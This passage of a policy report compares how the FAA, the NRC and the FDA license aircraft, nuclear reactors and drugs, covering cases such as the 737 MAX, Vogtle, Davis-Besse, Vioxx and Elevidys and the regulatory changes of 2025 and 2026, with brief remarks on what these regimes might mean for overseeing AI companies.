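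Two months after the act passed, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS when it certified the aircraft. The report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, acknowledged that the FAA had begun to address undue pressure at Boeing, but expressed doubt that the agency's oversight could identify future high-risk problems there. It made 14 recommendations. *U.S. audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX* (Shepardson, 2021) reports that the FAA accepted all of them and replied that it had already made substantial progress on reform.

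### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

In 2019, after the second crash, the FAA took back the power to issue an airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. In 2022 it did the same for the 787, because of production quality problems. Boeing's representatives could still make findings about designs.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit opening, blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory and closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place.

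The FAA had issued the certificate for every new MAX since 2019, so the agency itself must have approved this aircraft as safe to fly. Moving the final sign-off from Boeing to the government did not prevent the accident, partly because an inspector who examines a finished aircraft can't easily see bolts behind the cabin lining. The FAA then limited Boeing to producing 38 MAX aircraft a month.

In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue certificates for the MAX and the 787 in alternate weeks, and government inspectors issued them in the other weeks. Over eight months, the agency saw "comparable production quality findings" from the two groups (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). It gave Boeing back the power to certify all aircraft of both types from 20 July 2026 (Corry, 2026, *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX*). By then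 it had also raised the production limit to 47 a month.

The alternating weeks were a better test than a review of Boeing's procedures, because both groups inspected aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA would compare their work with its own. The comparison also can't reveal defects that both groups miss, such as missing bolts in a place neither can see. The FAA continues to inspect and audit Boeing's production. In *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026), the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, says its inspectors can now concentrate on finding defects earlier in manufacturing, which is when the door plug lost its bolts.

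## Operating licences for nuclear power plants

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a nuclear power plant and to run it. Up to five commissioners lead the agency. Its own staff make its safety findings, whereas the FAA delegates many of its findings to manufacturers. NRC staff also inspect plants during construction, when they can still see wiring and welds that later work will cover.

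### Two routes to a licence

Under the older route, set out in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, a company first gets a construction permit based on a preliminary design, then applies for an operating licence as the plant nears completion. The NRC may issue that licence only after making the findings listed in the eCFR's *Issuance of operating license*. Among other things, the company must have substantially completed the plant as the permit requires, and there must be "reasonable assurance" that running it will not endanger the public. While a hearing on the operating licence continues, the company may ask for permission to test the reactor at up to 1 per cent of full power.

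This route makes a company spend most of the money before it knows whether it will be allowed to operate the plant. Requirements can change during construction, as many did after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and opponents can contest the operating licence when the plant is already built.

In 1989 the NRC introduced a second route, the combined licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 approved to load fuel*. Under Part 52, the agency settles most questions about the design and the site before construction, and one licence covers building and operation. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with an acceptance criterion. For example, if the design keeps the cables of two backup systems apart, someone measures the gap in the finished plant and compares it with the distance specified in the licence. The company may not operate the reactor until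 the NRC finds that the plant meets the criteria.

By law, the criteria must be necessary and sufficient to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, as the licence requires. The NRC therefore can't use the final check to raise the standard. Under the eCFR's *Operation under a combined license*, anyone who wants a hearing before start-up must make an initial case that the plant has missed or will miss a criterion, and that this would matter for safety. Even if the commissioners grant the hearing, they can let the plant run in the meantime.

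### Vogtle Units 3 and 4

Southern Nuclear's two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first to start up under a combined licence. The NRC's commissioners approved the licences in February 2012 by four votes to one. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, publicly opposed the approval but had only one vote. He wanted to require the company to make the safety improvements that the agency had drawn up after the Fukushima accident, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues licenses for Southern's Vogtle project*.

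In 2021 Southern Nuclear reported about 600 places in Unit 3 where cables did not meet separation rules, according to WABE's *Nuclear Regulators Up Scrutiny Of Plant Vogtle, Citing Issues*. The rules are meant to stop one event, such as a fire, from disabling both a safety system and its backup. The NRC sent a special inspection team, which interviewed electricians and supervisors and reviewed dozens of the company's reports. Some of the affected cables served equipment for shutting down the reactor safely. The inspectors also found construction faults that the company had failed to identify and report, the NRC (2021) said.

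The agency rated the problem as having low to moderate safety significance and increased its oversight. It also announced that Southern Nuclear could not load fuel until the plant met the standards in the licence. The faults endangered nobody, because a reactor without fuel can't melt down, but the company had to do extensive rework.

Southern Nuclear completed the last of Unit 3's 398 inspections, tests and analyses on 29 July 2022, according to Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022). Five days later Andrea Veil, the director of the NRC's reactor office, signed the finding that Unit 3 met its acceptance criteria. Unit 4 received the same finding in July 2023.

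Veil said her agency had "independently verified" that the company had built the plant properly, though NRC staff did not repeat every test. The official notice of the finding, the NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022), explains that the staff relied mainly on the company's notifications and their own inspections of related work.

### Permission after start-up

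Once the NRC has made its finding, the list of tests generally lapses. Other conditions continue for as long as the plant runs. The most important are the technical specifications, a part of the licence that states which equipment must work and what the operators must do if it doesn't. In the NRC's standard version, a plant that loses one of its two emergency diesel generators must repair it within 72 hours or begin shutting down. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, such as the maximum pressure in its cooling system, the company must shut it down and may not restart it without the NRC's permission.

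These rules take effect without anyone having to prove that the plant is dangerous, because the company agreed to them in advance. The NRC sometimes lets a plant run past a time limit when it judges that a sudden shutdown would not improve safety, and it keeps a public record of these exceptions.

Reactor operators also need individual licences. Each operator must pass a written examination and a practical test, and renew the licence every six years. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor runs, with a more senior licence holder in the control room. Under NRC guidance, companies should give the operator the authority and the responsibility to shut down the reactor if its safety is in doubt. The operator does not need a manager's consent to stop the reactor, but restarting it requires a review of what happened and management's approval.

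The NRC also stations resident inspectors at each plant, a precedent for proposals to place government evaluators inside AI companies. The plant's operator must give the inspectors office space and let them go almost anywhere in the plant, and its employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors report to the NRC, which decides whether to order a shutdown.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, provides a further check. In 1956 it advised in a letter that there was too little evidence to be sure a proposed reactor near Detroit, Fermi 1, could run safely at its site. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, allowed construction anyway and withheld the letter. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to report publicly on each licence application.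 Fermi 1 partially melted down in 1966, injuring nobody. The committee still has no veto, but since 1957 a regulator that overrides its advice has had to do so in public.

### Safety goals and their legal force

The law requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't define it numerically. The NRC adopted safety goals in a 1986 policy statement, after it had licensed most of the plants now running. The goals limit the risk from a nuclear plant to a thousandth of the comparable risk people already face. The agency later added benchmarks for accidents inside the plant, which engineers can calculate more easily than deaths outside it.

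| What the number covers | Level |
|---|---|
| Prompt death in a reactor accident, for an average person living within a mile | 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents, or about 5 in 10 million a year |
| Death from cancer caused by the plant, for an average person within ten miles | 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes of cancer, or about 2 in a million a year |
| Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
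| Large, early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |

A fleet of 100 reactors that exactly met the core-damage benchmark of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years would average one a century. American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, with one core-damage accident at a large plant, Three Mile Island. That record is too short to confirm or refute the benchmark rate, so the NRC has to rely on calculation, as the FAA does with its one-in-a-billion standard. The nuclear benchmark covers all causes together, unlike the FAA's figure.

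None of these numbers is a legal limit, and a company can't obtain a licence merely by showing that its calculated risk is lower. The NRC uses the numbers to judge whether new requirements are worthwhile and whether to approve changes to existing plants. They may soon matter more, because a rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would let companies use calculated core-damage rates to help show that a change to a plant does not need prior approval, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

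### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham plant, east of New York City, in the mid-1980s. It had expected to pay less than $100 million but spent more than $5 billion.

After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required reasonable assurance that people near a plant could and would be protected in an emergency before it would grant a full-power licence. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that no plan could evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant on Long Island in time, and refused to take part in emergency planning. The governor of New York supported the county. Neither had legal authority over the reactor's safety, but meeting the NRC's condition depended on their help, which gave them a veto in practice.

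The company tested the reactor at up to 5 per cent of full power while the dispute continued. In 1987 the NRC changed its rule to let it accept a company's own plan and assume that officials would help in a real emergency. The agency issued a full-power licence in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar in return for higher electricity rates. The state later dismantled the plant.

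Opponents could reasonably say that the evacuation problem was real and that the NRC had weakened its criterion when a plant failed to meet it. The company could reply that it had built the plant with the government's permission and then faced a condition that only its opponents could satisfy. Either way, the evacuation question depended mostly on the site and would have been much cheaper to settle before construction. The NRC published its rules for combined licences the same month it licensed Shoreham.

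### Davis-Besse

In 2001 inspectors at an American plant found dangerous cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. A nozzle that broke off would leave a hole in the vessel. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for the end of March 2002.

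NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant, but the agency instead accepted a compromise under which the plant would shut down on 16 February. During the inspection that followed, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the cooling water. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had created a 6-in-1,000 chance of core damage over the preceding year, 60 times the agency's annual benchmark.

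The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. He also found that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, although its own standard was reasonable assurance of safety. The burden of proof had thus moved from the company to the regulator once the plant was running. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and said the staff had based its decision on safety.

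The NRC did not know about the corrosion when it agreed to the compromise, which extended the plant's operation by less than seven weeks. Resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had also missed it during the years the acid was eating into the steel. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about the plant, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. As with the 737 MAX, the regulator based its decision on what the company told it.

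But the staff already had enough evidence to draft an order, and they lacked a rule for deciding whether to issue it. In 2004 the GAO found that the agency had no specific guidance on when to shut down a plant over such a risk, and had instead used guidance written for judging licence changes. The plant's technical specifications required a shutdown if a leak through the vessel was confirmed, but did not cover a leak that was only strongly suspected.

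### Did licensing make nuclear power expensive?

President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), blames the NRC for the shortage of new reactors. Companies completed 133 civilian reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation, both at Vogtle. According to the order, the NRC tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without properly weighing the drawbacks, and its hourly fees rewarded slow reviews. The order adds that other energy sources also cause harm, for example through pollution. This is a serious argument against any approval system that considers only the product under review, because a coal plant may run in place of a safe reactor that waits years for approval.

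Vogtle supports part of the complaint. The owners expected to pay $14 billion for the two reactors, but the total came to nearly $35 billion, including money that the contractor Westinghouse paid to leave the project, according to WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*. A combined licence fixes many details before construction, and the company then needs permission to change some of them. The NRC now suggests that some of the changes it had to review at Vogtle may not have been important to safety.

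The builders caused many of the problems, however. Southern Nuclear had to redo its cables because workers had not followed the approved design, and Westinghouse went bankrupt during the project. Utilities had also begun to cancel reactor orders before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand grew more slowly and interest rates rose. Regulation alone therefore can't explain the gap between 133 reactors and two.

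Eash-Gates and colleagues examined five decades of American cost data in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) and attributed more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of the rise. Regulation may also have caused some of the soft costs, since stricter rules require more supervision and paperwork.

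The NRC's estimate of the savings from its own reforms also suggests that licensing has a limited effect on cost. Officials said the main licensing proposal of July 2026 could save the agency and the industry as much as $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). That is less than a tenth of Vogtle's overrun, although the figure may leave out projects that never started because of the old rules. Licensing probably made American reactors more expensive, particularly when requirements changed during construction, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause of their high cost.

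### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Trump's order called for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make a final decision within 18 months on any new reactor and within a year on continued operation of an existing one. The commission may pause the countdown only if the applicant is at fault. The order does not make approval automatic after the deadline, so a reactor without a licence still can't run. But a reviewer who needs more time now has to ask for it against a deadline, and the commission loses fees if it runs late.

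The NRC already completes some reviews in 12 months or less, as it did before extending the licences of the Hatch and Robinson plants in 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

The president also told the NRC to propose a complete revision of its regulations within nine months and finish it within 18, by late November 2026. The agency was still publishing proposals in the summer of 2026, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review the main licensing rule around the end of the year or early in 2027. The proposed changes are large:

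- Companies could renew an operating licence for 40 years at a time, up from 20.
- Applicants could propose their own alternatives to many fixed acceptance criteria without asking for an exemption.
- A separate rule would abolish the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and rely on numerical limits. This principle has guided American radiation protection for 50 years, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026).

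Fixed limits would help companies know when they have done enough, and Nieh presented the changes as improving clarity without lowering safety. The alternatives to fixed criteria would make decisions less predictable, because the NRC would have to judge more cases one by one.

In October 2026 the agency also adopted a final rule meant to resolve most contested licensing hearings in about a year. In November it announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, a phrase from Trump's order. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman supports the change. A narrower scope could save experts from reviewing familiar designs again, but, as with the FAA's special conditions, someone first has to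 recognise what is novel.

#### Reactors authorised by the Energy Department

The Energy Department can authorise some reactors without an NRC licence. In May 2025, a companion to Executive Order 14300 directed it to use this power for private developers' test reactors outside its own laboratories. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to create a fast route to commercial licences for designs that the Energy Department or the military had tested. The NRC was to review only risks from the new use, not those the other departments had already addressed.

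The final rule of October 2026 leaves the NRC more discretion than that. Applicants can use the other departments' analyses and test data, but they must still show that they comply with NRC requirements. They must also identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). But the Energy Department has a mission to promote nuclear power, and Congress created the NRC in 1974 to separate promotion from regulation. If NRC reviewers come to accept the department's conclusions without checking them, an agency that promotes nuclear power will have made part of the safety decision.

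#### The regulator's independence

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner whose term ran until 2029. The law that created the NRC allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said the president had fired him without cause. A White House spokeswoman said organisations were more effective when their leaders were "rowing in the same direction". Trump had also ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit important rules to the White House for review.

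Acharya (2026) reports in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that Nieh defended the agency's autonomy in June 2026 and argued that rising demand for electricity required regulators to license reactors faster. An elected government can legitimately tell a regulator to work faster and consider the benefits of nuclear power, and Congress asked for much the same in a 2024 law. Dismissing a commissioner without a stated legal cause is different because it gives the remaining commissioners a personal reason to avoid unwelcome refusals. The NRC can still refuse a licence, but its commissioners have less protection if they do.

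It is harder to tell whether the pressure has changed any safety decision. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, counted 27 sets of new rules and 71 guidance documents under revision and asked the NRC for its reasons for each change. They also asked for every formal objection by NRC staff to the reforms and management's response. Those records could show whether specialists had opposed a change on safety grounds and been overruled.

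## Drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration

In September 1960, the drug company Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. Supervisors gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. It was the second she had reviewed, and she recalled that they expected it to be "a very easy one" (quoted in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, 2026).

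Congress had required such applications since 1938, after an untested medicine killed 107 people, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Under the law, Merrell could start selling its drug unless the FDA refused the application within 60 days.

Kelsey worked with a chemist, who found mistakes in the translation of German documents, and another pharmacologist, who doubted the animal studies because animals absorbed the drug poorly. Kelsey thought the clinical studies did not support Merrell's claims, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. None of them could show that thalidomide was dangerous. But as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts, Kelsey could restart the 60-day clock by finding the application incomplete. She did this repeatedly for more than a year, while Merrell complained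 to her superiors. She also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide.

Kelsey deserved her presidential award, but the default rule favoured the company, and a less stubborn reviewer could have let the drug through by missing a date. She also had power only over sales. The historian John Swann points out in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'* that the 1938 law did not explain how anyone should oversee the testing of new drugs. Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients as an experiment. The FDA later counted 17 American children with birth defects linked to the drug,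 some of whose mothers had obtained it abroad.

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required the FDA to explicitly approve a new drug before it could be sold. The FDA had 180 days to decide, but a drug no longer went on the market automatically if the decision was late. Several proposals for AI would copy this requirement for explicit approval. The amendments also required companies to get consent from people in their trials, report side effects and prove that a drug worked. The requirement to prove that a drug worked grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's earlier hearings on drug prices and advertising, and had nothing to do with thalidomide. In a history published by the FDA, Robert Temple, a long-serving FDA official, called the demand for well-controlled studies "revolutionary".

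### From the first human trial to the decision letter

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. It may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders it to wait, and an ethics committee must also agree. The default rule therefore changes over a drug's life:

| Stage | What the FDA can do | If the FDA does nothing |
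|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Put the trial on hold | The trial may begin after 30 days |
| Before sale | Approve or refuse the drug | The drug stays off the market |
| After approval | Demand a warning or further trials, or withdraw approval | The drug stays on sale |

Trials usually have three phases. In phase 1, between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients. The FDA estimates that about 70 per cent of drugs continue after phase 1, a third of those continue after phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of those continue after phase 3, which leaves about six drugs in a hundred. Companies abandon most of the others themselves, partly because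 they know what the agency will demand. Before phase 3, a company normally discusses with the FDA what the trial should measure, then commits to a main measure and a method of analysis.

The company then applies for approval and pays a fee, now more than $4 million for a typical new drug. The FDA reviews the company's studies rather than testing the drug itself. Its physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists often reanalyse the data on individual patients, while inspectors visit factories and trial sites. Reviewers in each discipline write a separate review, and a senior official signs the decision.

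The agency can also consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who meet in public and take a nonbinding vote. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of earlier studies, found that the FDA usually follows its committees' advice and is usually more cautious when it departs from it. One of those studies found that the FDA tended to decide faster when a larger share of the committee voted for approval.

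At the end of its review, the FDA sends the company either an approval or a complete response letter, which lists the reasons the FDA can't approve the drug in its present form. The company may fix the problems and apply again.

### Substantial evidence

The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its maker claims. It defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts responsibly conclude that the drug works. A well-controlled trial has a comparison group. Researchers normally assign patients to groups at random and don't tell them which treatment they are getting.

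For decades the FDA generally expected two such trials. By convention, a useless drug has about a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to work in one trial. The chance that it does so in two independent trials is much smaller:

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

In 1997 Congress confirmed that the FDA could accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence. The law doesn't specify what counts as enough confirmation, so reviewers have to judge.

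The FDA judges a drug's safety by whether its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it, considering how serious their disease is and what other treatments they have. It has no fixed limit like aviation's one in a billion, so it can approve a cancer drug that kills some patients and refuse a headache pill with a small fraction of that risk. The FDA is fairly strict about the kind of evidence of effectiveness a company must bring, but its criteria for how much benefit justifies how much harm are much looser.

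### Vioxx and harm found after approval

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a certain harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of patients). If a million people took the drug in its first year, as many as 1,000 of them could be harmed.

The FDA keeps collecting reports of harm after it approves a drug, and it can restrict how doctors use the drug. But *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a 2016 review for emergency physicians, called the agency's reporting system underdeveloped.

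Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. The next year, in a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, 0.4 per cent of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, which the trial couldn't rule out because it had no placebo group. The FDA could not simply order a new warning at the time and had to negotiate the wording, which took until April 2002. In September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes with it as with a placebo.

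About 20 million Americans took the painkiller Vioxx. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Congress gave the agency the power to order drugmakers to add warnings and run further trials.

*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*, a study of harms identified between 1997 and 2019, lists Vioxx among products whose dangers the FDA overlooked or the manufacturer hid. Three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over Vioxx and three other drugs, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions.

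Few approved drugs are later withdrawn, as Vioxx was. *How safe are new drugs?* found that Canada later withdrew 4.2 per cent of the drugs it approved between 1990 and 2009, and cited an earlier American study that put the figure at 16 of 548, or 2.9 per cent. But a low withdrawal rate can also mean that a regulator is slow to act. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on the condition that its maker run another trial. That trial failed in 2019, but the company contested the withdrawal and Makena stayed on sale until 2023.

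### Harmful approvals and harmful delays

A regulator can approve a harmful or useless drug, or it can delay a useful one. Suppose reviewers think a new heart drug has an 80 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 20 per cent chance of causing 500 deaths a year. They could wait a year for another trial. On average, the wait would cost 700 lives:

0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 500 = 700

But if the FDA approves the drug and it turns out to be harmful, hundreds of families will know whom to blame, and Congress will hold hearings. If the agency waits and the drug turns out to work, 1,000 people will die of heart disease, and nobody will be able to tell which of them it would have saved. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to wait too long. The calculation does leave out one risk of approving the drug early. Once patients can buy it, fewer will join a trial and risk getting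 a placebo, so a harmful drug might stay in use for many years.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. According to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an essay against slow ethical reviews, he found that the law had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety. Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. The essay also cites a calculation that for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best threshold would be a 23.9 to 27.8 per cent chance of approving a useless drug, rather than the usual 2.5 per cent. The exact figure depends on how much weight the analysts give to side effects compared with lost months of life, but a higher threshold is plausible because a patient with no other treatment loses less by trying a drug that fails.

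Patients can draw attention to the harm caused by delay if they organise. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Four years later the agency created accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory measurement, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a later trial. Since 1992 more than a tenth of new drug approvals have used this route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

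### Approvals just before the deadline

Congress also tried to reduce delay in 1992 by letting the FDA charge companies for reviews. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and promised in return to meet deadlines. For a new drug, the deadline is currently ten months after the FDA accepts a standard application and six months after it accepts a priority one. A drug isn't automatically approved if the FDA misses the deadline, but the delay angers the companies that pay the fees and the members of Congress, who must renew the fees every five years.

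After 1992, approvals bunched together in the weeks before the FDA's review deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether deadline pressure affected safety by comparing drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Drugs approved close to a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious kind of warning. Both estimates were very uncertain because few drugs had such problems. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

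FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the corrected figures did not support the conclusion. The researchers published a correction but stood by their main finding. Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in a larger analysis in 2012.

Drugs with difficult safety questions take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline undecided. They may also be more likely to cause safety problems later, so the deadline may not be the cause of those problems. There is strong evidence that deadlines change when the FDA decides, but weaker evidence that they make its decisions worse. The same doubt applies to the 18-month limit that President Trump has set for nuclear licences.

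### Aduhelm and Elevidys

Senior FDA officials can overrule the reviewers below them, and two recent cases show how differently this can turn out.

Biogen developed Aduhelm to treat Alzheimer's disease by removing amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 the company stopped both phase 3 trials because an interim analysis predicted failure. Biogen then analysed more complete data. In one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on a placebo, but in the other the drug had not helped. More than a third of patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, mostly without symptoms.

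The FDA's clinical reviewers favoured approving Aduhelm, but its statistical reviewer found the evidence insufficient. In November 2020 the agency asked 11 outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval because Aduhelm reduced amyloid, although the agency had told its advisers that it was not relying on amyloid as a surrogate. Leaders of the neuroscience office and the drug centre supported the decision over the statisticians' objections. Three of the advisers resigned. Two House committees later investigated the approval process and called it "rife with irregularities", including meetings with Biogen that the FDA had not properly documented. Medicare, which insures most older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, so few people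 ever took the drug. Medicare's decision worked much like a second veto, independent of the FDA. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

The officials' reasoning had some basis. In 2023 the FDA gave full approval to a related drug, lecanemab, after a completed trial found that it modestly slowed patients' decline, but Aduhelm had lacked such evidence.

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Its maker, Sarepta, sought accelerated approval because treated patients produced a shortened version of the muscle protein they lacked. FDA reviewers did not think that producing the shortened protein reliably predicted a benefit. An FDA advisory committee voted 8 to 6 in favour of approval. In June 2023 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, overruled the reviewers and approved the therapy for four- and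 five-year-olds who could walk.

That autumn, a phase 3 trial of 125 boys failed on its main measure of movement. In June 2024 Marks overruled his staff again, citing better results on secondary measures, and extended the approval to nearly all patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment.

In July 2025 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused at first, then agreed within days. The agency soon let it resume shipments for patients who could walk. In November the FDA restricted the therapy to those patients and added its most serious type of warning.

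Both teenagers belonged to a group that Marks had added over his reviewers' objections. But the reviewers had mainly doubted that the therapy worked, and had not predicted these deaths. Marks explained his decisions in memos that the FDA published alongside the reviewers' objections, so outsiders could see who had overruled whom and why. Doctors can't remove a gene therapy from a patient who has received it, so the later restriction could protect only new patients.

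### Changes in 2025 and 2026

#### Leadership and staff

Marty Makary, Trump's FDA commissioner, resigned in May 2026 after a series of scientific disputes, dismissals and leaks. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had been the agency's top food official, replaced him temporarily. Trump nominated a White House aide, Heidi Overton, but withdrew her name in November because Senate support was weak. Sara Brenner then became acting commissioner, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). Acting heads can normally serve only 210 days. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term.

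Most approvals depend more directly on the heads of the review centres. In September the health department named Michael Davis and Karim Mikhail permanent directors of the drug and biologics centres, according to Reuters' *US names acting FDA drug, vaccine chiefs to permanent posts* (2026). But leaders above them can intervene. In April 2025 Brenner, then a senior FDA official, told vaccine staff to delay an expected decision on Novavax's Covid-19 vaccine. The FDA approved the vaccine a month later with new restrictions and demands for further study.

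The FDA also cut about 3,500 positions in April 2025, though the health department said it had spared reviewers and inspectors. The office that answers doctors' and patients' questions about drugs lost at least three-quarters of its staff, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. Other employees took early retirement. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 and that drug companies were finding it harder to deal with.

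#### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 Makary announced vouchers meant to shorten reviews from 10–12 months to 1–2 months for drugs that served national priorities, such as affordability or manufacturing in the United States. A council of senior officials discussed the reviewers' recommendations, but the relevant centre still made the final decision, and the legal standard for approval did not change. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual.

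Critics suspected that the agency was favouring companies that had met Trump's demands, such as lowering prices. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A voucher did not guarantee approval. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* notes that the agency refused bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disease, after a shortened review. It is too early to know whether the fast approvals were less safe, since safety problems can take years to emerge, as they did with Vioxx.

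The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department denied this. Career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still under review.

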